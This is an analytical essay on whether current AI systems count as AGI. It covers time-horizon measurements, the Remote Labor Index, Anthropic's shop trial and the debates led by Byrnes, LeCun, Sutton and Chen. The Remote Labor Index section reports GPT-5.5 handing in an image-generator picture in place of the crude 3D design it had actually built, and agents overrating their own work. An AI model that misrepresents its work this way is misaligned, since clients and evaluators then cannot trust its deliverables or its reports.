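If a panel of judges finds that AI systems could do at least eight of these by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses.

Ordinary professionals can do only seven of the ten tasks, so Brundage can't win unless AI also does prize-calibre work in literature, film or science. He could therefore lose the bet even if AI could do most people's jobs. He could also win with a system that couldn't hold a job, since none of the tasks requires dealing with the same customers for six months.

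### Time horizons

One way to measure how long an AI system can work without help is its time horizon. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, developed the method. It pays skilled people to do a set of mostly software tasks, some of which take seconds and others many hours, and records how long they need. It then has an AI agent attempt each task several times and fits a curve to the results:

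$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time the task takes a person, and $\beta$ describes how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the formula gives a success rate of 50%, so $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon. The horizon is based on how long a person takes, and the agent may finish much sooner.

An 80% success rate means odds of four to one. If $\beta$ is 1, doubling the length of a task halves the odds of success, so the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. This is close to what METR found for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its original 2025 paper, where the 50% horizon was about an hour and the 80% horizon was about 15 minutes. An employer may need more than 80% reliability. On the same curve, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about ten minutes, although METR's data provide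 little evidence about success rates that high.

A simple calculation shows why reliability falls so quickly. Suppose that closing a quarter's accounts takes 20 steps, the assistant does each step correctly 95% of the time, and an error at any step ruins the result. If the errors are independent, the chance of a correct result is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

With these odds, the assistant has a better than even chance of completing up to 13 steps correctly, but its chance stays above 80% only for up to four. This assumes that it never notices its mistakes. If it caught and fixed four out of every five, each step would end up correct 99% of the time, and the chance of a correct result would rise to about 82%. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, which real errors aren't. Misreading the instructions at the start can spoil every later step, while a misspelled supplier name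 might not matter. Still, the calculation suggests that a system's ability to check its own work could matter as much as its accuracy on the first attempt.

The time horizons METR measures have grown very quickly. In January 2026, it put GPT-4's horizon at about three and a half minutes and GPT-5's at about three and a half hours, though a correction in March lowered recent models' figures by up to 20%. By May, METR could report only that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks the model usually completes and longer ones it usually fails. Its suite had too few of the longer ones left, and METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

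Even if a 16-hour horizon were accurate, it wouldn't mean that a model could do every two-day job. METR's tasks come with clear instructions, and most can be scored automatically. Few jobs outside programming have both of these features.

### Paid freelance projects

The *Remote Labor Index* (RLI) is closer to the Charter's definition and tests whether agents can do work that clients have paid for. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought samples of past work from freelancers on Upwork and added some from elsewhere. The final set has 240 projects in 23 categories, including architecture, animation, audio editing and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the largest took over 100 hours and cost more than $10,000.

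An agent receives the client's brief and files and must deliver the finished work. Three human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The evaluators agreed about 94% of the time. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The evaluators know which version is the professional's, so they might judge the agent's more strictly, but many of the early failures were too obvious for that to matter, such as an eight-second video for a client who had asked for eight minutes.

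Manus, the best agent in October 2025, succeeded at six projects, an automation rate of 2.5%. Those projects were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%. Across all the agents, evaluators found poor quality in 46% of deliverables, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%. Some deliverables had more than one of these problems.

Scores have risen rapidly since then. In mid-2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. A later ranking by Scale Labs, which developed the index with the center, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 17.92%, GPT-6 Astra at 20.83% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.25%, a lead of one project over GPT-6 Astra.

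Both better models and a stronger harness contributed to the increase. The Center for AI Safety gave the newer agents more than 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours per project. It also added a second agent that criticises each deliverable as a demanding client would, because the first tends to overrate its own work. The published scores don't separate the effect of the models from the effect of this setup. That matters little for judging whether AI can do the work, but it makes the trend a less reliable guide to how well the next model will perform.

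Agents still have trouble judging finished work. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to replace its human evaluators and set the judge's threshold so that its overall results for earlier models matched theirs. On two newer models, the judge was far too lenient, although it ranked models in nearly the right order. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while people had accepted 6.25% and 8.33%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and deliver realistic pictures of it. Its 3D model was crude, so it used an image generator to make an attractive picture instead. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and inspect the geometry, and operating such programs is one of the things agents do worst. In the 20-step calculation, agents couldn't repair errors like this because they wouldn't detect them.

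The difficulty with software was already visible in the original study. Mazeika and colleagues tested GPT-5 with a harness that let it see the screen and use a mouse, and with another that only let it type commands. It did better with typed commands, at 1.7% (four projects) against 0.8% (two projects). The difference could easily be chance, but it is no evidence that GPT-5 could use a computer as an office worker does.

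The RLI results also make time horizons harder to interpret. Agents do no worse on projects that took professionals longer, and may even do slightly better. If compounding errors were the main obstacle, they should do worse on longer projects. The kind of work seems to matter more than its length. Agents can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly. A 16-hour time horizon in software is therefore weak evidence that agents can do 16 hours of architecture work.

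A score of 21% suggests that the best agents are well below the Competent level on this sort of work, since an agent as good as the median professional should match or beat the original freelancer about half the time. But the projects aren't a representative sample of all cognitive tasks, and a test with more writing and programming would probably give higher scores. *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* is a set of 122 professional tasks whose results graders can verify. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard for it, the best agent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, has a pass rate of 45.9%. Its average score is higher, at 77.4%, presumably because that figure includes credit for partly finished work. Clients rarely pay for partly finished work, so the pass rate is more relevant to whether the agent could be left alone.

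The RLI also leaves out much of what makes jobs difficult. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that require talking to the client, working in a team, or waiting for results to appear, as with improving a website's search ranking. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on the RLI and two other tests to go along with real usefulness. But they argue that the tasks are so well defined and self-contained that even a high score wouldn't mean AI could take over whole digital professions.

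### Letting an agent run a shop

Running a business involves most of what these tests exclude, including customers who change their minds and mistakes whose consequences appear later. *Project Vend* (2025) is Anthropic's own account of a trial it ran with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. For about a month in 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payments. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on the office's messaging system, while people from Andon Labs did the physical work.

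The model found suppliers for unusual requests and refused to order harmful items, but it lost money. It turned down an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost about $15. When customers started asking for tungsten cubes as a joke, it bought a large number and sold them for less than it had paid. It also told some customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. An employee pointed out that a 25% discount for Anthropic staff made little sense when they were nearly all of its customers. The model agreed and announced it would end the discounts, but was offering them again within days.

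Newer models did better in a second phase later that year, and the shop mostly stopped losing money. Anthropic attributed much of the improvement to making the agent follow procedures, such as checking an item's price and delivery time before making a promise. Staff could still talk it into bad decisions. All of these models are much older than Claude Opus 5.5 or Astra, so the shop can't show how well a current agent would do. It is more useful as an example of failures that a short test would miss. Each decision about a discount was simple, but it was hard to stick to the right one a week later, which depends partly on learning on the job.

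### Slow adoption or missing capability?

AI systems don't do most economically valuable work today. They may be capable of much more of it but firms have been slow to let them, or they may not be able to do it well enough. The difference matters under the Charter's definition, because a system that could outperform people at most work would meet that definition even if nobody used it yet.

Supporters of the first explanation can point to factories, which took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because they had to be rebuilt around them. Firms that use AI must similarly give agents access to their records, decide who is responsible for mistakes, and divide jobs differently between people and machines. The image generator DALL-E 2 is an early example of ability that went unused. Morris and colleagues rated it Expert in principle but perhaps only Competent in practice, because most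 people couldn't write the instructions it needed. Most small firms also wouldn't build a setup as careful as the one the Center for AI Safety used for the RLI, so the same models may do worse in ordinary offices.

Some reorganisation already seems to be happening. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that clients were asking for new combinations of skills and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours. This fits a market in which clients are still working out how to use AI. It is weaker evidence about what AI could do unsupervised, because clients still hire people for these projects and both companies have an interest in showing that AI and freelancers work well together.

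The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in late 2025 that if AI systems were really like human workers, firms would adopt them faster than they hire people, because a model can read all of a company's documents within minutes and there is no risk of a bad hire. A firm doesn't have to redesign its accounts department before a new clerk can start. On this view, the need for so much reorganisation for AI is a sign that the systems lack some capability that clerks have.

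The RLI supports this argument because it removes most barriers to adoption. No manager has to approve the agent, no law keeps it out, and it gets all the necessary files and software, yet it still fails at almost four projects in five. Failures on this scale also make slow adoption look sensible. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. If every attempt used the whole budget, each acceptable deliverable would cost about $950, including the cost of failed attempts, compared with the average freelancer's fee of $633. Most attempts cost less than the limit, so the real comparison would be better for the agent, but the client would also have to check every result because they couldn't know in advance which ones would be good.

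Missing capability therefore seems to explain better than slow adoption why AI doesn't yet complete whole projects unsupervised, at least projects of the kinds that the RLI covers. Slow adoption is a more plausible explanation for parts of jobs, such as drafting reports or writing code for charts, where Mazeika and colleagues found agents matching professionals in 2025. The import firm could probably let its assistant prepare most invoices today, and may not have done so only out of habit. It has a better reason to keep the office manager's final check, because an assistant that books a freight charge under the wrong date is also likely to approve the mistake.

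## Real AGI as a different kind of learning system

Better training may be enough to fix an assistant whose work always needs checking, but some researchers think developers are building these systems by the wrong method and that real AGI will come from a different kind of learning system. Steven Byrnes, whose definition of AGI appeared earlier, holds this view, as do Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. They agree that learning to predict human text isn't enough, but disagree about what should replace it.

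### Byrnes's argument from the brain

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) argues that the human brain has a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that LLMs lack. His main evidence is the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which he regards as a single learning algorithm that starts out nearly blank and runs on about 100 million similar units. He reasons that the algorithm can't be very complicated because the plan for the whole brain has to fit in a rather small genome. Yet it enabled humans to invent farming, science and rockets, which had little to do with survival on the savannah. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories about how the cortex works, but nobody has turned one into a program that can do what a cortex does.

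Byrnes argues that LLMs get most of their power from imitation. Pre-training teaches a model what a person would write next, and the model then writes it. People also learn from each other, but differently. Someone who hears a remark they don't understand usually notices and says "huh?", whereas an LLM-style imitator would learn to repeat the remark in similar situations. Children who grow up without a grammatical language will create one, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language. Byrnes is sure that an LLM trained on data without grammar would not create a grammatical language.

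In 2026, Byrnes illustrated the difference with a thought experiment in which millions of LLMs are sealed in a box for thousands of years, with a virtual world to explore but no new human data. He doubts they would build up science and an economy as humanity did. They might have a new idea, but they couldn't absorb it into their weights and then build the next idea on it, and so on for centuries. He argues separately that a model can't acquire the ability to keep learning by imitating someone who has it.

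His practical test is founding a company and growing it to $1 billion in annual revenue with no human help. He expects that LLMs will never manage this, whatever tools and further training they get, but *Foom & Doom 1* states this as a belief and doesn't defend it. The brain shows that a better learning algorithm is possible, but LLMs might still reach the same abilities by another route.

### LeCun's world models

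LeCun left Meta in late 2025 after about 12 years as its chief AI scientist (Tech Times, *Yann LeCun World Models Bet*, 2026). His new company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion. In July he still considered LLMs a dead end, according to Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026). He accepts that they are useful, especially for writing code, but said this is "not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all" (The News, *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*). He thinks intelligence starts with action rather than words, and that a model that learns the structure of language has no direct contact with the things the words refer to.

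LeCun wants to build systems around a world model, which predicts how a situation will change, including in response to the system's own actions. He thinks that training one to predict the next frames of a video, as an LLM predicts the next token, wastes effort on details that nobody could predict. Suppose a camera at a loading dock shows a forklift about to bump a badly stacked pallet. The boxes will predictably fall, but nobody could predict how every loose strip of tape will flutter.

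LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which he introduced in 2022. As Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *AMI Labs ou l’ambition d’une IA qui comprend le monde* explains, a generative model tries to reconstruct the details of a scene, whereas JEPA aims for an abstract representation of what matters in it. One network, the encoder $E$, turns each scene into a list of numbers called an embedding. A second network, the predictor $P$, takes the embedding of the present scene $x$ and, in versions meant for planning, an action $a$. It predicts the embedding of the scene that follows, $y$. In simplified form, training lowers

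$$\lVert P(E(x), a) - E(y) \rVert^2$$

which is the squared distance between the predicted embedding and the actual one. Since the encoder is learning too, it can drop the fluttering tape and keep the position of the boxes. A useless encoder that gave every scene the same embedding would also bring this quantity to zero, so training needs some additional way to keep the embeddings informative.

To plan, the system also encodes its goal, such as the pallet standing safely on a shelf. It then tries out sequences of actions in the predictor and picks the one whose predicted final embedding is closest to the goal's. If the predictor forecasts that a hard push will leave the boxes in a pile, the system rejects that push before acting. After the first real action, it observes the dock again and plans again.

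An LLM agent can also think through consequences, but it mostly does so in words. A verbal description leaves out most of what determines whether a pallet will topple, but very little of what determines whether an invoice is correct, so LeCun's argument is stronger for operating forklifts than for accounting. The position of his company, AMI, may also be less absolute than his slogans, since Techniques de l'Ingénieur says AMI now presents world models as a complementary path.

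### The driving argument

On 22 November 2026, LeCun repeated his best-known comparison in reply to Elon Musk, who had just declared that superintelligence was here, citing an Anthropic mathematician's announcement of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude. LeCun replied that this was a strange kind of superintelligence if there were still no "level-5" cars, which could drive themselves anywhere a person could (NDTV, 2026). He wrote that most 17-year-olds can learn to drive in 20 hours of practice, while AI developers have billions of hours of training data. He added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without prior training.

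One user answered that "the 17 year old had 17 years of training". The forum post *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026) had already made this argument in detail. It describes driving lessons as fine-tuning after roughly two decades of pre-training, and cites an experiment in which Dubey and colleagues disguised the objects in a simple video game. People normally finished the game in under two minutes, but needed more than 20 when they could no longer recognise objects such as ladders and enemies by sight. Much of what looks like fast learning therefore comes from prior knowledge.

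Byrnes accepted this in the comments but didn't think it closed the gap. He thought no known general-purpose learning algorithm would drive as well as a person after the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, with all the videos and books it could use, followed by 30 hours in a real car. If one could, he argued, the car companies would have taken this far easier route. He also noted that deafblind people are basically as intelligent as anyone else, although they miss most of the sensory data that supposedly makes up a human's pre-training.

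The post estimated about a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing system could learn to drive as well as a person from roughly two years of varied driving. The larger system would need over a thousand times the memory of a Tesla's onboard computer. If "two years" means continuous driving, that is hundreds of times more practice than a teenager gets. The post's author also agreed that a few ideas for human-like learning are missing, and the disagreement is mainly about how exotic those ideas will turn out to be.

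Another user objected that "superhuman" driverless cars were already carrying paying customers. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* reports that by mid-2026 Waymo's cars had driven about 200 million miles autonomously on public roads. A person driving 12,000 miles a year would need almost 17,000 years to go that far. Tesla's customers had covered 10 billion miles using its software, but with a human supervising. So driverless taxis exist, but no car yet meets LeCun's standard of driving anywhere. Neither mileage figure measures how safe the cars are.

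A bigger problem for LeCun is that both companies already train their driving software inside learned world models. Waymo's model generates artificial camera and laser-scanner data for billions of simulated miles. LeCun could reply that such simulators reproduce the details he wants to ignore. Still, the lack of a world model can't be the whole reason that cars need so much data. The post mostly attributes this to the cars' small onboard computers. A Tesla has room for around 32 billion weights, while a brain has some 150 trillion connections, although nobody knows how many weights one connection is equivalent to.

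Robots fit LeCun's argument better. AP's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) describes entrepreneurs rushing into the field by mid-2026, but investment isn't evidence of skill. Byrnes points out that robots under human remote control already seem cheap and quite capable, and that a person can learn to operate a new one within hours. So robots mostly lack something that can replace the human operator.

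The comparison with teenagers, who can learn to drive in 20 hours, is a good reason not to call current AI superintelligent. It isn't evidence for JEPA in particular, because no JEPA system has learned to drive that quickly either.

### Sutton's case for experience

People often cite Sutton's 2019 essay on AI's "bitter lesson" for the other side of this debate. Rogers (2026) quotes its main claim, that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective", and distinguishes two readings. On the "hard" reading, scale is all you need, which would seem to favour ever larger LLMs. On the "soft" reading, methods that rely on computation keep outperforming those that rely on human knowledge.

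Sutton's own view of LLMs follows the soft reading. As youngju.dev (2026) summarises it, the essay named two general methods, learning and search. LLMs have scaled up learning, but from human text, which is finite and second-hand. They are still weak at search, which here means interacting with the world to create new data. They might therefore be the largest example yet of building human knowledge into a machine, the approach that lost in chess and Go.

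Sutton wants an agent that learns from the results of its actions. Notes on his podcast interview, RDCO's *Richard Sutton on Dwarkesh Patel* (2026), list four parts of such an agent: a policy that chooses actions, a value function that estimates how well things are going, perception that works out the current situation, and a world model that predicts what an action will lead to. Suppose the import firm's assistant books a freight charge wrongly and a supplier complains a month later. The complaint would be valuable data for such an agent because it shows what the booking led to. An LLM is trained on what other bookkeepers wrote, but the result of its own booking never changes its weights.

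LeCun and Sutton both want world models, but they disagree about where most of the learning should come from. In 2016, LeCun compared machine learning to a cake. According to RLHF Book's *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, learning to predict unlabelled data was the cake, learning from labelled examples was the icing, and reinforcement learning was only the cherry on top. Sutton wants most of the learning to come from reinforcement. LeCun's metaphor describes LLM training surprisingly well, so LeCun must object to what LLMs predict rather than to learning by prediction.

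Byrnes combines the two positions, since he thinks the brain learns from reward and also plans with a world model. Unlike both men, he hopes nobody builds such a system soon. He expects it to be much more dangerous than an LLM, and he criticises researchers who promote their alternatives to LLMs as more controllable. AMI's stated aims include "controllable and safe" systems.

### What the alternatives can do so far

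AMI has little to show so far. According to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*, chief executive Alexandre LeBrun said the startup can't release a product in three months because it "starts with fundamental research". LeCun has given no definite date for a first world model. Tech Times reported that preprints from his circle in May 2026 supported JEPA's choice of what to predict, but showed that current models remain brittle. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026) reports that AMI and similar companies disclose very little, so outsiders can't check much else.

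The best results for the general approach come from game-playing systems developed elsewhere. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes two of them. One, EfficientZero V2, learns a model of each Atari game and uses it to search through possible moves. After about two hours of play per game, its median score was 1.29 and its mean 2.43, on a scale where a human player scores 1. It still did badly in some games where rewards are rare and a player has to explore for a long time.

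Dreamer 4 learned to play Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play. It built a world model from the recordings, practised entirely inside that model, and became the first agent to obtain diamonds without practising in the game itself. It outperformed earlier methods that used 100 times as much data. It also learned most of what each action does when only 100 of the hours included the players' key presses and mouse movements.

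These systems show that a learned world model can replace a lot of real experience. How efficient they are depends on whether imagined experience counts. Byrnes thinks it should, because a person replaying a game in their head isn't taking in anything new during that time. Each system learned only certain games and can't do unrelated tasks such as reading an invoice. No general learner of the kind Byrnes, LeCun and Sutton describe was publicly known as of late 2026.

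### Does reinforcement learning already go beyond imitation?

One reply to all three is that LLMs stopped being pure imitators when developers began to train them heavily with reinforcement learning. A model that tries many approaches to a mathematics problem and learns from the ones that work is learning from the results of its own actions. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, attribute major gains in capability to the growing amount of computation spent on this. Some researchers do question whether it counts as reinforcement learning in the full sense, among them Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*

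*LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (Byrnes, 2026) argues that imitation contributes far more than reinforcement learning, though it agrees that reinforcement learning matters a great deal in practice. In pre-training, the model gets a correction on every token, whereas in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens and find out only whether the final answer was right. Byrnes estimates that even if reinforcement learning took half of all training computation, it might supply only 0.01% of the information.

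In a made-up example, he measures the contributions in bits, where each bit doubles the chance of success. Suppose an untrained network has a chance of 1 in $10^{100}$ of writing a correct solution, pre-training raises this to 1 in 1,000, and reinforcement learning raises it to 9 in 10. Then pre-training supplied $\log_2 10^{97} \approx 322$ bits and reinforcement learning $\log_2 900 \approx 10$. The last ten bits turn an unreliable system into a useful one, but they are a small part of the total. This fits an experiment he cites, in which a model without reinforcement learning could generally solve the problems that the version with it could solve, if it got 1,000 or so tries.

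Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) reported the opposite. After reinforcement learning with a method called ProRL, a model solved problems that the original model failed however often it tried. Byrnes suspects that the original model knew the steps but could rarely get them all right in one attempt. If a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time, it will succeed on average once in $10^{20}$ attempts. If training raises each step to 95%, its chance of success rises to 36%, as in the earlier bookkeeping example, even though it has learned no new kind of step. He admits that the studies are old by the standards of the field and used weaker models than the leading ones.

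Commenters objected that counting bits doesn't measure how much the information matters. Much of what a model gets from pre-training is facts, such as which pastry a certain bakery is known for, while a much smaller amount of information could change how it reasons about everything. Byrnes makes a better argument with AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go purely by playing against itself. Within days, it surpassed what people had worked out about these games over centuries. This shows that reinforcement learning can create a great deal of new knowledge, but Byrnes sees nothing on that scale in LLMs. When a model produces a new proof, mathematicians can usually follow it with concepts they already have.

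This is stronger evidence about how LLMs got their present abilities than about how far reinforcement learning could take them. Go was also an unusually easy subject for AlphaZero, since a computer can play out a game quickly and can always determine who won. Byrnes himself leaves open whether LLMs could master a field far from anything people have thought about if their answers were easy to check.

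### Failed predictions and the search for a new method

Critics have a poor record of naming things that LLMs can't do. One user, who had mocked ChatGPT in 2024 for miscounting the Rs in "strawberry", told LeCun that he sounded the same. Games without rules defeated every leading model as recently as the spring of 2026. Byrnes himself used to say that LLMs would plateau. He withdrew the word in 2026, remarking that chess engines haven't plateaued either, since they keep getting better at chess. He now claims only that LLMs will never match people in some respects, above all in building new concepts on top of other new concepts for months or years. This narrower claim is more plausible but harder to test, because he can respond to any success by saying that he meant some other ability. His test of founding a company is useful partly because he couldn't respond that way if an LLM passed it.

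Even if LLMs can't become real AGI, they might help invent it. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes replies that he expects LLMs to be a research tool like search engines and software libraries, and that he thinks what happens after the discovery matters more than who makes it. The second point holds for the dangers of real AGI but not for when it arrives, since LLMs that are capable researchers could bring the discovery forward by years.

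Recent events have made the first answer harder to defend. In 2025, Byrnes cited the Riemann hypothesis to show that a problem can stay unsolved for a long time despite a million-dollar prize. If the proof announced in November 2026 holds up, an LLM helped solve that problem. New learning algorithms can also be tested on small problems with little compute, which should suit systems that learn best from quick, clear feedback. But if Byrnes is right that the decisive algorithm will look unimpressive until late, those tests may not identify it.

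### A sharp jump or a continuous scale?

Byrnes estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance think LLMs are on a smooth path to superintelligence. On that view, AGI is one point on a continuous scale, like the levels of Morris and colleagues, and reaching it need not feel like an event. Byrnes expects the new kind of system to go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent in two years at most, possibly in a single training run. He thinks crossing that gap might take between zero and 30 person-years of research. He says crossing the same gap takes millions of person-years in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid progress.

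Byrnes argues that an LLM absorbs human knowledge from text, so it looks impressive early and then has trouble going further. A brain-like system would have to work everything out from scratch, so it would look unimpressive until its algorithm was good enough to figure things out in general. If an algorithm can reach the human level without copying people, he sees no obvious reason for its progress to stop there. Developers could also enlarge it, speed it up and run many copies. He guesses that training would need only about one gaming graphics chip, so tens of thousands of groups could do it. None of this requires the AI to improve itself, though he thinks self-improvement could shorten the process further.

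A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* disputes most of these steps, arguing that someone will first build a weaker, less efficient version and run it on a very large cluster, long before anyone can train a superintelligence on one chip. Developers could make that version useful earlier by combining it with LLMs or adding imitation to it. The core of an LLM would also fit in a 30-page guide, yet today's models took years to develop. Chess and Go programs took many years to pass through the range of human ability, and even with AlphaZero's method, going from a skilled human's level to far beyond the best humans might take 30 to 300 times more computation.

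Byrnes challenges defenders of the gradual view to name the bottleneck that would hold a system near the human level for years. The commenter suggests computing efficiency, which seems reasonable, since a system that needs a thousand times more computation than a brain could be useful and still slow to improve. The argument about imitation is stronger, because Byrnes explains why brains don't imitate as LLMs do but not why developers would leave out a shortcut that has already worked.

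| What we could observe | If the jump is sharp | If the scale is continuous |
|---|---|---|
| The new kind of system in the years before superintelligence | Obscure, with niche uses at most | Useful and improving, perhaps as part of an LLM |
| Computation for the first impressive version | A few chips | A very large cluster |
| Time from first impressive results to superintelligence | Two years or less | Longer, with time spent at each level of ability |
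| The economy beforehand | Not wildly different from today's | Already growing much faster because of AI |

A middle possibility is that a better way of learning spreads quickly, leaving several companies with similar systems. A commenter on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* notes that training by automatically checked rewards became central to every frontier model within 2025 alone. A similarly fast spread would be abrupt for anyone who had planned on slow progress.

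The sharp-jump view predicts almost nothing unusual before the jump, so the lack of an impressive rival to LLMs isn't evidence against it. It would be strong evidence against this view if LLMs began to found and run large companies unaided, or if a brain-like learner appeared and then stayed near the human level for years. It would be strong evidence against the continuous view if an obscure system overtook every LLM within a few months. A sudden rise on a single test can't decide between the two views, because LLMs can produce one too, as they did on ARC-AGI-3.

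## The view that current systems are already AGI

Byrnes, LeCun and Sutton think nobody has built real AGI yet. Others think it already exists, and that people who still ask for "real AGI" are asking for superintelligence or a copy of the human mind. The philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen made a careful case for this view in a February 2026 comment in *Nature*. If their argument held for the models available then, it holds at least as well for Astra.

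### Judging machines as we judge people

Chen and colleagues start from a common informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can. Erika Johnson, writing for their university, explains that they look for both breadth and depth, so a system has to do well in many fields, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning. They accept that any exact threshold would be arbitrary but think it is easy to recognise clear cases, such as that people have general intelligence and pocket calculators don't.

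They then rule out some requirements that critics tend to add. General intelligence can't require perfection, because even experts have gaps in their own fields, or mastery of every cognitive task, because nobody has that. It also doesn't need to exceed human ability or use a human-like mechanism, since the brain may be only one way to produce intelligence.

Chen and colleagues think we should judge machines by their behaviour in conversation and problem solving, as we judge people, since we don't look inside other people's heads to check that they understand us. They sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The next includes gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The top tier is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. They argue that LLMs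 have passed the lower two. In a Turing test at their university in 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans.

According to *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, Chen and colleagues add that we credit individual people with general intelligence on "much weaker evidence". If we credit a new clerk with general intelligence after ten minutes of conversation, it seems unfair to deny it to a system that can also solve olympiad problems.

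But the same evidence can support different conclusions about a person and an LLM. Ten minutes are enough for the clerk because we already know a lot about people. We don't need to test whether someone who can talk sensibly about invoices will remember the conversation next week, because they almost certainly will, but an LLM that talks just as sensibly may not. In the comments on the Daily Nous post, the philosopher Tim Maudlin compares this to buying fruit. A glance is normally enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree, but not once you know that people have spent years making convincing imitations.

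Maudlin also objects to defining intelligence by what a system can do. In principle, a giant look-up table that listed a good reply to every possible conversation could pass any typed test, yet nobody would call the table intelligent. No actual LLM works this way, since 100,000 possible tokens allow $10^{100}$ sequences of only 20 tokens, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Maudlin accepts that the table would be impossibly large but says this is irrelevant to the conceptual point. He seems right that performance doesn't define intelligence, but it can still be evidence of intelligence. An LLM has far too few weights to store all its answers, so it must be working many of them out. Astra's success in games it had never seen is further evidence of this.

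### Memory, bodies and goals

Chen and colleagues answer most of the usual objections by pointing to humans or imagined beings with the same limitation. LLMs make things up, but people also have false memories and state them confidently. LLMs have no bodies, but we would call an alien intelligent if it contacted us only by radio, and the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Chen and colleagues answer the objection that LLMs lack a world model by arguing that having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different.

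Their reply about bodies fits poorly with their definition. Daniel Story, another commenter, points out that they define general intelligence by the cognitive tasks humans do, but dismiss the demand for a body as human-centred bias. Controlling a hand is arguably one of those tasks. They could answer that "almost all" leaves room for exceptions, but the strength of that answer depends on how much of human thinking serves movement, which Pennachin and Goertzel thought was a great deal.

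One objection is that LLMs need far more data than children. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to learn is just as good as one who took a year. The two are equally good at chess, but the reply works only if intelligence is the skill someone ends up with, which Chollet denies.

On autonomy, they compare LLMs to the Oracle of Delphi, who answered only when asked. Will Conner, a commenter who found many of the replies hasty, thinks general intelligence plausibly requires forming new goals in unfamiliar situations and adapting to reach them. A radio alien or an oracle might then be intelligent without being *generally* intelligent. I doubt we can settle this from the meaning of the word "general". An oracle that answered every question about an import firm's accounts would be a very impressive mind, but somebody else would still have to do the accounts.

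David Duffy, a commenter defending this view, makes the most persuasive comparison when he likens LLMs to people with neurological conditions. Korsakoff's syndrome, for example, can leave someone unable to recall recent conversations, but we don't conclude that they have lost their general intelligence. So a lack of lasting memory doesn't by itself mean that LLMs lack general intelligence. It can still be an important deficit, because a person with severe amnesia couldn't keep a firm's books without constant help.

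*Turing cycles* (2026), a reply to the *Nature* comment, objects that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI". "General intelligence" can mean something that a disabled, inexperienced or unemployed person has in full, but "AGI" has also come to mean a machine that could take over most work. A strong case that LLMs have general intelligence is therefore only a partial case that they are AGI.

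### "Minimum viable AGI"

*AGI is Here*, a LessWrong post from February 2026, reaches the same conclusion from personal experience. Its author had spent about two weeks with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, and listed what he would probably have said in 2018 if someone had asked him what AGI could do:

1. Think, including new reasoning.
2. Plan, including actions that nobody has imagined before.
3. Achieve goals, including intermediate goals that it sets for itself.
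4. Be flexible enough to make a meaningful attempt at most tasks a human can do.

He thinks it is hard to deny that the two models meet the first three. He admits that the fourth is debatable, since neither model can make a peanut butter sandwich, but attributes this to the software and robots around the models. He calls the result "minimum viable AGI", meaning AI just general enough to deserve the label. This minimum doesn't include fully solved continual learning or a body, which he says people often have in mind.

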